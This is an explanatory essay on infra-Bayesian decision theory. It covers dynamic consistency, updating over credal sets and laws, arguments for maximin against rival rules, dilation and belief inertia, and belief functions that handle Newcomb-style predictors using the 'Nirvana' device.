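An update rule is dynamically consistent if the agent's preferences after seeing the evidence match its earlier preferences about what to do in that case. If two policies differ only after a certain history, the one that looks better once the agent has updated on that history must also have looked better at the start. Appel and Kosoy made dynamic consistency the first requirement for their theory, and it led them to add scales and constants to credal sets.

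The proof is short in terms of functionals. Write S for the denominator of the update rule, h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g). Rearranging the rule gives

h(Lf + (1 − L)g) = h((1 − L)g) + S · h(f | L, g).

The left side is the value, before the evidence, of a plan that yields f if the observation occurs and g if it does not. On the right, only h(f | L, g) depends on f, so when S is above 0, a choice of f that has a higher value after the evidence also has a higher value before it, and vice versa. For the urn with c = 1, S is 1 and h((1 − L)g) is 0, so the values before and after are equal. With c = 1/2, S is 2/3, and the values before the evidence are 2/3 of those after it.

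The argument requires the agent to use the same g before and after it sees the evidence. The agent must therefore remember what it would have done in the other branches, or at least what that would have been worth. If g stays the same, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, because updating on L and then on L′ has the same effect as updating once on their product.

Normalisation doesn't affect these comparisons, because it shifts and rescales every value alike. Appel later preferred the raw update for theoretical work, because an agent may need to recombine beliefs that it has updated on different evidence, and it can't do this if it has rescaled each of them by a different factor. In practice, normalising is still convenient, since the masses would otherwise shrink with every observation.

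### Updating a prior over laws

The overall belief of an agent with laws h₁, h₂, … and prior weights ζ₁, ζ₂, … is their weighted mixture. Appel and Kosoy's infra-Bayes theorem describes what evidence does to this mixture. Let Sᵢ be the denominator of the update rule for hᵢ. Then

h(f | L, g) = Σᵢ ζᵢ · Sᵢ · hᵢ(f | L, g) / Σᵢ ζᵢ · Sᵢ.

The agent updates each law separately, multiplies its weight ζᵢ by Sᵢ, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This follows from the rearranged equation above because a mixture averages the values of its laws, so each law contributes ζᵢ · Sᵢ · hᵢ(f | L, g) to the numerator.

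For a single probability distribution μ, Sᵢ is the ordinary likelihood. Expected values under μ add up, so the terms in g cancel:

[μ(Lf) + μ((1 − L)g) − μ((1 − L)g)] / [μ(L) + μ((1 − L)g) − μ((1 − L)g)] = μ(Lf)/μ(L).

If every law is a single distribution, the theorem reduces to Bayes' rule, and the agent's utility in other branches cancels out. It need not cancel when a law contains more than one distribution, because the lowest value of a sum need not be the sum of the lowest values. In the urn, Murphy chooses one number, t, which affects the bet on black and the payment on yellow in opposite directions.

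For general laws, Sᵢ is the difference in value between getting 1 and getting 0 wherever the observation occurs, with g as the payoff elsewhere in both cases. For a credal set and an event L, it equals the lowest probability of L when g = 0 and the highest when g = 1.

The same evidence can therefore count for or against a law, depending on g. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two laws about the urn. Under the open law, t can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Under the even law, the urn holds thirty balls of each colour, so t is 1/3. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow.

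| Payment on yellow | S, open law | S, even law | New weight, open law | New weight, even law | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The even law gives "not yellow" a probability of 2/3 in both rows, while the open law allows anything from 1/3 to 1. If yellow would have paid 1, the open law gains weight as though it had given the evidence a probability of 1. If yellow would have paid nothing, it loses weight as though it had given the evidence a probability of 1/3. The weights are meant for choosing well under this prior, and they aren't a neutral measure of how well each law predicted the evidence.

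### When the agent cannot update

The rule fails when S = 0, just as Bayesian conditioning fails on evidence of probability 0. With a credal set, it can also fail on evidence that might have been quite likely. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is black, and that a red or yellow ball would have paid nothing. The chance of black could have been as high as 2/3, but S equals the lowest possible chance, which is 0. Murphy can set t to 0, and then nothing the agent plans to do with a black ball affects its worst case. If a red or yellow ball would have paid 1 instead, S is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the update works.

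A prior over several laws makes this failure less likely. A law with S = 0 gets a new weight of 0, and the agent continues with the others. In the black ball example, if the agent also gave some weight to the even law, S would be 1/3 for that law, and the agent would continue with it alone. The update fails only if S = 0 for every law with a positive weight. Then no action in this branch could have improved the plan's value under any of those laws, so the earlier plan gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

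### Should beliefs depend on utilities?

In ordinary Bayesian theory, an agent can update its beliefs without considering its utility function. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, two agents with the same prior and evidence can end up with different beliefs because they have different utility functions, or because they would have acted differently in a situation that never arose.

In an example from Appel and Kosoy's introduction, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In the copying environment, it scores 1 for naming the side that is showing and 0 otherwise. In the reversing environment, it scores 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it scores 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

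Suppose the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2 in both environments. If the agent conditions each environment separately, it is indifferent between the answers, because each one earns 0 in one of the environments. With the constants included, the lower expectations before normalising are as follows.

| What it would have said after tails | Say "heads" now | Say "tails" now |
|---|---|---|
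| "tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

Now that the coin has landed heads, the agent should say "tails" if it would have said "tails" after tails, because its plan already earns 0.5 in the copying environment from the case where the coin lands tails. If it would have said "heads" after tails, its plan doesn't earn that 0.5, and it should say "heads" now.

A reader of the introduction made the example harder to accept by changing one payoff, so that "heads" earns 0.1 instead of 0 in the reversing environment when the coin lands heads. Saying "heads" then guarantees at least 0.1, while saying "tails" might earn nothing. The update rule still recommends "tails", by 0.5 to 0.3, to an agent that would have said "tails" after tails. The reader asked why the agent should defer to its past self after seeing the coin.

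To make its beliefs independent of utilities, an agent must give up either maximin or dynamic consistency. In the urn example, both plans pay c if the ball is yellow, but maximin prefers betting on red when c is below 1/2 and on black when c is above 1/2. If the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, an update rule that ignores c will therefore contradict its plan for some values of c.

Economists already knew of this conflict. The sure-thing principle, one of Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, holds that if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect which option is better. Maximin violates this principle in the urn example. Epstein and LeBreton showed that if an agent keeps Savage's other axioms and is dynamically consistent, its updating must be Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this result by letting preferences after the evidence depend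 on payments in branches that did not occur. *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* instead proposes a weaker notion of consistency, which models with multiple priors can satisfy because it does not imply the full sure-thing principle.

Kosoy replied to the reader that the same question arises for Bayes' rule. Priors are subjective, so one could also ask why an ordinary Bayesian's present beliefs should follow from its past ones. She thinks consistency matters most when the earlier self can decide how its later selves will act, as the designer of a learning algorithm does. Learning guarantees are stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm meant to satisfy them should stay consistent with it. The urn example shows the loss that inconsistency can cause. With c = 1, an agent that expects to switch to red values its prospects at 1/3, while one that can bind itself to black values them at 2/3. The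 first agent would therefore pay up to 1/3 in advance to stop itself from switching.

This defence assumes that the earlier self has nothing to learn from the later one except the evidence. Kosoy acknowledged that an agent sometimes has reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning. For example, an agent that runs computations may change its beliefs about the outside world in ways the usual rule does not allow. She pointed out that the usual rule applies again if the agent treats the results as evidence.

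Another reader doubted that agents with limited resources need full consistency. The standard arguments for it describe agents that lose money through inconsistent bets. These arguments depend on the agent returning to much the same situation, which may never happen if it keeps revising its whole picture of the world. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets. She allowed that a concrete learning algorithm might use a simplified update rule, depending on the type of algorithm and the constraints on its design. She suspected that an agent that can always get from any state of its environment to any other would lose little by forgetting everything except the current state.

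## Why choose by the worst case?

Maximin violates Savage's sure-thing principle and makes an agent's updated beliefs depend on its utilities. Two main arguments support using it despite these drawbacks. Economists derived the rule from conditions on an agent's preferences, and Kosoy defends it by pointing to what it guarantees.

### The axioms behind maximin

The first argument is a theorem in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. In the paper's setting, an option gives the agent a lottery in each state of the world. An equal mixture of two options gives the agent, in each state, a half chance of each option's lottery.

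Three of the axioms are standard. They require that the agent can rank all options consistently, that its preferences have no sudden jumps, and that it never prefers an option that is worse in every state. The worst-case rule comes mostly from the other two axioms.

- Certainty independence: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for every h that gives the same lottery in all states.
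- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it finds any mixture of the two at least as good as f.

The classical independence axiom is stronger than certainty independence because it allows h to be any option. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the classical axiom ignores hedging. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportion, and an agent is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on red. An equal mixture of the two bets wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, and uncertainty aversion allows the agent to prefer this mixture to either bet. Classical independence rules out that preference. It requires the agent to remain indifferent after each bet is mixed equally with the bet on red. This turns the bet on black into the equal mixture and leaves the bet on red unchanged, so the agent must be indifferent between the mixture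 and the bet on red.

By the theorem, an agent satisfies the five axioms if and only if it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options. To prove the theorem, Gilboa and Schmeidler assign each option f a value h(f), the utility of a sure lottery that the agent finds equally good. Certainty independence implies that h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for constants c and a ≥ 0, and uncertainty aversion makes h concave. By a separation theorem, each option then has a distribution under which its expected utility equals its value and every other option's expected utility is at least that other option's value. The set in the theorem is the closed convex hull of these distributions.

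The resulting functional is a crisp infradistribution, so the theorem does not cover every belief that an infra-Bayesian agent can reach by updating. In the three-colour urn with a payment of 1/2 on yellow, the agent that had learned "not yellow" valued bets on red and black at 1/2 each. If we halve the prize on both bets, red is worth 1/4 and black is still worth 1/2. Halving the prizes amounts to mixing each bet with a sure 0, so the updated preferences violate certainty independence. The agent's preferences between complete plans still satisfy it. The example does not contradict this, because halving the prizes on red and black without halving the payment on yellow does not mix a complete plan with a sure thing.

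The theorem also does not explain why an agent should be averse to uncertainty. If the axiom of uncertainty aversion is reversed, a similar proof yields an agent that ranks options by their highest expected utility. The axioms do not determine which set of distributions the agent should have, either. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that if the set contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, the axioms imply the minimax rule that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for cases without a known prior.

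### A floor under expected utility

Kosoy justifies the maximin policy by what it guarantees, without assuming any attitude to uncertainty. If the true distribution P belongs to the credal set C, then a policy's expected utility under P is at least its minimum over C, however the unmodelled part of the world behaves. The maximin policy has the highest minimum, so no other policy can guarantee more on the same information. Appel and Kosoy note that the agent will do better than this bound when it is not facing an adversary. A policy's maximum expected utility over C guarantees nothing, because its expected utility under P could be much lower.

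Kosoy extends the argument to learning. If a class of laws is learnable, a sufficiently patient agent can get close to the utility guaranteed by any law in the class that the true environment satisfies. She has also reported an unpublished theorem that covers nearly any guarantee one might want, where a guarantee sets a minimum expected utility for each possible environment. According to the theorem, for a series of ever stricter guarantees, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose maximin policy meets the strictest guarantee possible.

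The bound applies to expected utility, so a single outcome can still fall below it. It is guaranteed only if C contains the true distribution.

### Three rival rules

Suppose that a coin's chance of heads, p, lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and that an agent must take one of four options.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expectation | Highest expectation | Hurwicz, equal weights | Largest regret | Best for some p? |
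|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | no |
| Small bet | 7 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 | no |
| Bet on heads | 12 | 0 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 5.4 | 6 | yes, p ≥ 0.4 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 8 | yes, p ≤ 0.4 |

Maximin selects the sure payment. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expectations, and with equal weights it selects the bet on heads. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available at each p and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, which here is the small bet. E-admissibility, Isaac Levi's rule, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so it permits either large bet and rules out the other two options.

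E-admissibility does not assign a value to each policy. An infra-Bayesian agent averages such values over its laws, and its update rule also uses them, so adopting E-admissibility would require replacing both the averaging and the update rule. The agent would also lose its guarantee, because E-admissibility permits a bet whose expected payoff may be only 1.2 when the agent could have had 4.

Hurwicz's rule does assign values, but they need not be concave. With a weight of 3/4 on the highest expectation, the bet on heads is worth 7.5 and the bet on tails 5.8, but half a stake on each is worth only 5.25. Hedging lowers the value below that of either bet, which cannot happen when the value is a minimum over a set of a-measures. With equal weights and only two outcomes, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility at the midpoint, p = 0.45. In both cases, the agent gives up the highest worst-case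 expectation. Any weight on the best case would also break the device that Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana, a fictitious best outcome attached to cases that a hypothesis rules out. Nirvana works because a minimum ignores the best outcome. Appel has pointed out that a purely best-case agent could use a fictitious worst outcome instead, so this device alone is not a reason to prefer maximin.

Under minimax regret, an option that the agent would never take can affect its choice. Removing the bet on tails from the table lowers the largest regret of the bet on heads to 2.8 and that of the small bet to 3.4, so the agent switches from the small bet to the bet on heads. A functional that values each option by its own payoffs alone cannot produce this switch. Kosoy has noted that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the table, we can do this by adding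 a constant to the expected payoffs under each distribution, equal to 9.6 minus the best expected payoff available under it. The constant is 2.4 at p = 0.1 and 0 at p = 0.8. The lowest values of the four options are then 4, 5.8, 3.6 and 1.6, so maximin selects the small bet. However, the belief now depends on which options are available.

### Is the agent too pessimistic?

A reader of the infra-Bayesian texts objected that people do not choose plans by their worst case, in which one might have a fatal stroke within seconds. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either, because it applies maximin only within each law. One law in its prior can cap the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that law and plan accordingly. She compared this to reasoning from a logical theory, where the agent assumes the worst among the worlds that fit the theory and so obtains whatever gains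 it can prove from it.

As the meteor example showed, a law under which every plan is equally bad doesn't affect the agent's choice. But a law that doesn't constrain the subject of a bet can affect it, because the agent could avoid the risk by declining. Suppose a bet wins 1 if the next odd-numbered bit is 1 and loses 1 otherwise. Under one law, the chance of a 1 is at least 0.6, so the bet is worth at least 0.2. Another law doesn't constrain the odd bits, so the bet is worth −1 in the worst case. The agent accepts only if the first law has more than 5/6 of the weight. The prior therefore limits the pessimism without removing it, and the agent will pass up many bets until it has learned enough.

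Rohin Shah raised a related objection in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter. He argued that human risk aversion looks quite different from worst-case reasoning, and that someone who suspects the odd bits favour 1 might reasonably make a small bet. Kosoy answered that infradistributions correspond to concave functionals, which are a fairly general way to represent risk aversion. Shah was not fully convinced, because a belief is also supposed to describe the world, and the description that fits the evidence might not yield the right amount of caution.

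### Dilation

Dilation is a standard objection to credal sets. In Roger White's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, X is a statement about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 1/2. The coin then lands with X showing, which means it landed heads if and only if X is true. Your new probability of heads is therefore your probability for X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if not-X is showing. White argues that if you know you will have a particular credence whatever you see, you should already have it.

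Whether dilation harms an infra-Bayesian agent depends on the payoffs. Suppose that after the toss the agent can either bet on heads for a prize of 1 or take a sure 0.4, whichever statement is showing. The plan to bet in both cases is worth 1/2. An agent that conditions each distribution separately will value the bet at 0 once it sees the coin and take the 0.4, so it would pay up to 0.1 beforehand to avoid looking. The infra-Bayesian update also counts the value of the bet in the case where the other statement shows. With X showing, betting on heads is worth x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 before normalising, while taking the 0.4 is worth 0.2 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan.

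If the offer stands only when X is showing, the infra-Bayesian agent takes the 0.4. The bet now wins only if the coin lands heads and X is true, so its expected payoff is x/2, which could be 0. Dilation still occurs here, but the evidence did not cause it, because the bet already had a lower expectation of 0 before the toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends credal sets with a similar point, that the probability of heads with X showing was imprecise all along, even though the probability of heads on its own was precise.

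### Belief inertia

The opposite worry is that evidence may change too little. Suppose two hypotheses give the evidence probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the first has prior probability q. Its posterior probability is

p₁q / (p₁q + p₂(1 − q)).

If q can be anything from 0 to 1 and neither p₁ nor p₂ is 0, the posterior can also be anything from 0 to 1, no matter how strong the evidence is. An agent that conditions each distribution this way learns nothing about which hypothesis is true.

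The infra-Bayesian update can avoid this problem. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. It sees one flip and then bets on the next for a prize of 1. Separate conditioning gives both bets a lower expectation of 0.1 after either result. But a plan to bet on whatever the first flip shows wins with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in either case. If the first flip is heads, the infra-Bayesian values before normalising are as follows.

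| After tails, the agent would have had | Bet on heads now | Bet on tails now |
|---|---|---|
| a bet on tails | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| no bet and no payment | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the agent follows the evidence although it never had a probability for either coin. The second row is harder to defend, because the agent bets on tails just after seeing heads. If only the heads branch can pay, the plan's worst case is the coin that favours tails, since that coin rarely leads to this branch and, when it does, usually lands tails next. Dynamic consistency commits the agent to that plan.

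An agent that gives the two coins separate prior weights avoids this result. Each coin is then a law with a single distribution, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Inertia remains if one law allows every sequence of flips, because no betting plan then has a worst case above 0. Walley accepts this consequence for credal sets. He considers complete ignorance a trivial state of belief and does not expect a model of it to be very useful in practice.

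### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise beliefs lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose an agent knows it will be offered two bets, one after the other, on the same coin toss, and the chance of heads, p, lies between 0.1 and 0.8. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The expected payoff is 15 − 25p for A and 25p − 10 for B.

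| Plan | p = 0.1 | p = 0.8 | Lowest expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only A | 12.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Accept only B | −7.5 | 10 | −7.5 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that judges each bet alone refuses A and then B, because each has a worst case of −5, which is less than 0. It ends up with nothing when it could have had 5 for certain. An agent that chooses among whole plans accepts both. It doesn't have to bind itself in advance to accept B, because once it has A, accepting B guarantees a total of 5, while refusing B leaves a worst case of −5.

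Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chandler, and Sahlin and Weirich, found a kind of rule that does forbid it, and that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele defend rules that merely permit refusing both. Maximin over whole plans is stricter than those rules, but only if the agent foresees the second offer. If B comes as a surprise, the agent has already refused A and will refuse B too. Even then, an agent with a single probability p for heads accepts at least one bet, because A has a positive expected payoff whenever p is below 0.6 and B does whenever p is above 0.4.

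### Confidence in one's own learning

Some philosophers think that imprecision is required, not just permitted. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2015) starts from a problem that Gordon Belot posed. An agent receives an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and estimates the probability that the sequence is periodic. The agent succeeds if this estimate eventually moves to the correct side of 1/2 and stays there. An agent is open-minded if, after any finite stretch of data, more data could still move the estimate to either side of 1/2. It is modest if it gives its own success a probability below 1.

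Belot proved that no single prior is both open-minded and modest. An open-minded agent fails on some sequences because they make it keep changing its mind forever. The sequences on which it succeeds form a meagre set, which is very small in the topological sense. Yet the agent must be certain at the start that it will succeed, so it is not modest.

Weatherson constructs a set of priors that avoids this. He starts with an open-minded prior that gives equal weight to fair coin flips and to a distribution over periodic sequences. He then lists sequences that would keep this prior switching from one side of 1/2 to the other forever. Each member of his set gives half its weight to the original prior and spreads the other half over the listed sequences. The set succeeds only if, after some time, all its members stay on the correct side of 1/2. This never happens on a listed sequence, because at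 every stage some member that gave the sequence no weight behaves like the original prior and will switch sides again. Every member gives the listed sequences a total probability of 1/2, so the agent as a whole puts its chance of failure at 1/2 or more.

The construction has limits, most of which Weatherson acknowledges. Once a pattern has repeated twice and begun a third time, the set of priors collapses to a single prior, and the agent is no longer modest. The agent also never takes seriously the possibility that a sequence becomes periodic after an irregular start. Weatherson replies that he only needed to show that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible, and he sketches a way to make the modesty last longer.

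Defenders of a single prior can answer in three ways. They can deny that modesty is required, because a topologically small set can still have probability 1. For example, sequences in which the proportion of 1s tends to 1/2 form a meagre set, but a fair coin produces one with probability 1. They can also reject countable additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up in the usual way. Belot's result depends on it, and Weatherson includes it in his definition of a precise Bayesian. Finally, they can argue that the defences of imprecision conflict. In Weatherson's argument, something can be true of every prior in the set without being true of the agent. He notes that, according to Seamus Bradley, the best replies to dilation require the opposite view. The infra-Bayesian treatment of dilation relies on neither view, because it compares the values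 of whole plans. Weatherson's agent conditions each prior separately and has no rule for choosing actions, so his argument, if it succeeds, supports imprecise beliefs but not maximin.

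## What is a belief function, and how does it handle worlds that predict the agent?

In the urn examples, the agent's plan determined what it would win but had no effect on which ball was drawn. Other people's behaviour, however, often depends on what an agent plans to do. For example, a lender may offer a loan only because she expects the borrower to repay it, although he decides whether to repay long after he has the money. In such a world, the agent needs a separate belief for each policy it might follow.

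A belief function Θ is a map that gives, for each policy π, an infradistribution Θ(π) over complete histories. Maximin then selects the policy with the highest E_Θ(π)[U]. Later texts call Θ a law. (In the unrelated theory of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, a "belief function" assigns each event a number for how strongly the evidence supports it.)

In the simplest case, the agent believes in one ordinary environment e. Following π in e gives a single probability distribution over histories, π·e, and Θ(π) contains only that distribution. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty over a set of environments, Θ(π) is the closed convex hull of the distributions π·e for every e in the set. In an ordinary environment, each observation depends only on the history so far. Belief functions can also describe worlds that no set of such environments can, where an observation also depends on what the policy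 would do later or would have done in other circumstances.

If we rescaled each Θ(π) by its own factor, we could no longer compare policies. We therefore normalise the whole belief function at once, so that the lowest value over all policies is 0 for the constant function 0 and 1 for the constant function 1.

### Consistency

Appel and Kosoy's original definition, in *Belief functions and decision theory* (2020), also covers partial policies, which specify the agent's actions after some histories but not others. The belief function assigns each partial policy a belief about the history up to the point where the policy stops specifying actions.

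Suppose that a light comes on after the agent's first action. It is green with probability 0.4 if the agent's policy is to press a button the next day, and with probability 0.6 if it is not. A partial policy that gives only the first action leaves the button open, so its belief should contain every probability of green from 0.4 to 0.6. In general, let p be a partial policy, and let pr_p be the operation that cuts every history off where p runs out. The first consistency condition is

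Θ(p) = closed convex hull of the union of pr_p(Θ(π)) over all full policies π that complete p.

The other condition concerns stubs, which are partial policies that stop after a finite time:

Θ(p) = { (m, b) : pr_s(m, b) is in Θ(s) for every stub s that p extends }.

An a-measure over infinite histories therefore belongs to the belief if all its finite beginnings do. The theory includes such an a-measure because no finite set of observations could rule it out. Given the two conditions, the whole belief function can be recovered from its values on full policies alone, or on stubs alone. For this reason, Appel later dropped partial policies and gave a simpler definition that uses only full ones. It requires that E_Θ(π)[U] = E_Θ(π)[U′] whenever U and U′ differ only on histories that π cannot produce.

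The 2020 definition also includes a continuity condition, which requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have only a small effect on the present. The light can depend on whether the agent will press the button on each of the next 100 days, but it cannot depend on whether the agent will press it every day for ever, because a single omission on an arbitrarily late day would then change the colour now. Appel and Kosoy use this condition to prove that a best policy exists.

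### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a world that predicts the agent comes from William Newcomb. According to *Newcomb's problem*, Robert Nozick first analysed it in a philosophy paper in 1969. The agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega, a perfect predictor, has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

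In Newcomb's problem, the belief function Θ assigns a single distribution to each choice. The agent certainly gets $1,000,000 under Θ(one-box) and certainly gets $1,000 under Θ(two-box), so it one-boxes.

Representing Omega with a set of ordinary environments, each with fixed contents in box B, is less straightforward. The box holds the million in one environment, where Omega predicted one-boxing, and is empty in the other, where Omega predicted two-boxing. If the agent applies maximin to these two environments unchanged, it two-boxes. Appel and Kosoy therefore send an agent that acts against the prediction to Nirvana, a fictitious best outcome that they treat as an infinite reward.

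| Action | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, ordinary payoffs | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box, ordinary payoffs | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One-box, with Nirvana | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Two-box, with Nirvana | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The trick works because Murphy picks the environment after the agent has settled on a policy, so the choice of environment can depend on the policy even though no single environment does. Murphy avoids environments where the agent would reach Nirvana, which leaves only the one whose prediction is true. Taking the minimum over environments therefore plays the role of the predictor. The same method works for more complicated problems. For each policy the agent might have, the set contains an environment that predicts that policy, and any action that contradicts the prediction leads to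 Nirvana.

The predictor can be imperfect. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem*, it is 99% accurate. In the model, each environment fills the box according to its prediction with probability 0.99 and does the opposite with probability 0.01. One-boxing is worth $990,000, while two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

### When both boxes are transparent

The method depends on the agent having a chance to prove a false prediction wrong. In one version of the transparent problem, the agent can see into box B before it chooses, and Omega fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box when it sees the box full. A policy specifies one choice for an empty box and one for a full box. An agent that one-boxes on a full box gets the million.

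Suppose the agent would take both boxes if box B is empty and only box B if it is full. Murphy can pick the environment built on the prediction that the agent always two-boxes, in which box B is empty. The agent takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets $1,000. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do if box B were full, but box B is never full in this environment, so the agent never reaches Nirvana. Its policy is worth no more than always two-boxing.

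The problem goes away if Omega has a small chance of error. Suppose that 1% of the time, Omega does the opposite of what its prediction requires. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing a full box, the box is still full 1% of the time, and the agent then one-boxes and goes to Nirvana. Murphy won't choose an environment with any positive chance of this infinite reward, so the prediction has to match the agent's policy in both situations.

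| If B is empty | If B is full | Payoff, perfect Omega | Lowest value with Nirvana, perfect Omega | Lowest value with Nirvana, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| two-box | one-box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 990,010 |
| one-box | two-box | 0 | 0 | 10,010 |
| two-box | two-box | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

Perfect prediction does not cause the trouble. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also covers a version in which a perfect Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent will two-box on seeing it empty. Her *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that the method then finds the best policy, which is to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one, earning $1,001,000. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent will two-box on an empty box, it leaves the box empty, and the agent can prove the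 prediction wrong by one-boxing.

In that version, the agent is willing to make a bad situation worse so that it never arises. In the version where the method fails, the agent has to accept less in a good situation for it to arise, and a false prediction prevents the agent from reaching it.

Appel and Kosoy found a way to keep the set of environments even when the predictor is perfect. They let a history that ends in Nirvana count as possible although its probability is 0, as if the probability were infinitesimal, and call the resulting objects surmeasures. Murphy avoids every environment in which Nirvana is possible in this sense. The agent can also use the belief function directly, without environments, which gives the correct payoffs in the third column of the table.

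### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal belief functions

These cases fall into three nested classes of belief function.

A belief function is causal if it comes from a set of environments, or more generally from a set of environments with scales and constants attached. For example, a slot machine that pays with an unknown probability between 0.2 and 0.6 is causal because the result depends only on whether the agent pulls the lever. Opaque Newcomb is also causal as a belief function about payoffs, because an ordinary environment that pays $1,000,000 after one-boxing and $1,000 after two-boxing gives the same Θ.

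Pseudocausality is a weaker condition. It requires that nothing depend on what the policy would do in situations that cannot arise. In symbols, for any two policies π and π′,

if (m, b) is in Θ(π), and π′ could produce every history to which m gives mass, then (m, b) is in Θ(π′).

Under such an m, the two policies differ only in situations of probability 0, so replacing π with π′ must not make m impossible.

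Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal but not causal. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Since the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads, no set of ordinary environments gives this belief function. But heads comes up half the time, so the distribution for an agent that pays includes histories that an agent that refuses could never produce, and the pseudocausality condition does not apply to this pair of policies.

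Acausal belief functions need not meet either condition. In the transparent problem with a perfect Omega, for example, Θ for an agent that always two-boxes contains the outcome "box B is empty and the agent takes both". An agent that two-boxes only on an empty box could produce the same history, so pseudocausality would require the second agent's belief to contain that outcome too. It does not, because the second agent always finds a full box.

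Appel and Kosoy prove that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one, and that removing Nirvana restores the original. Every causal belief function corresponds to a set of environments. The Nirvana method with infinite reward therefore works exactly when the belief function is pseudocausal.

An infinite reward is awkward to combine with utilities between 0 and 1, so Appel later studied what happens when Nirvana is worth only 1. The chance of reaching it then has to make up for the harm that a false prediction does. If every Θ(π) is a credal set, the condition is that for all policies π and π′ and every μ in Θ(π),

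μ(histories that π′ cannot produce) ≥ x · d(μ, Θ(π′)),

where x is a number between 0 and 1, and d is the total variation distance from μ to the nearest distribution in Θ(π′). The left side is the chance that an agent with policy π′ can prove wrong the prediction that it has policy π. The right side measures how much the false prediction changes what happens. If this condition holds and no ordinary outcome has a utility above x, the agent can allow for false predictions without changing the value of any policy.

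In the transparent problem with a 1% error, a false prediction can change the distribution by 0.99 while the agent has only a 0.01 chance of disproving it. The largest x is therefore 1/99, and Nirvana must be worth at least 99 times the best ordinary payoff, or about $99 million. If Nirvana were worth only the best ordinary payoff, $1,001,000, an agent that one-boxes only on a full box could expect at most 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000 in the worst case. Always two-boxing is also worth $11,000.

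### Four ways to write the same belief

Nirvana has so far looked like an addition to the theory, and some readers have objected to it for that reason. They argue that the infinite reward has no natural origin and that the trick merely restates the assumption that Omega is right. Appel also thought it was a hack until he worked out how to convert between different ways of writing a belief about the world.

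A first-person belief takes the agent's behaviour as an input, while a third-person belief describes the whole world, including the agent. A static belief is about complete histories, while a dynamic belief gives a starting state and a rule for what happens next.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | for each policy, a belief about the history | a belief about the starting state and, for each state and action, a belief about the next observation and state |
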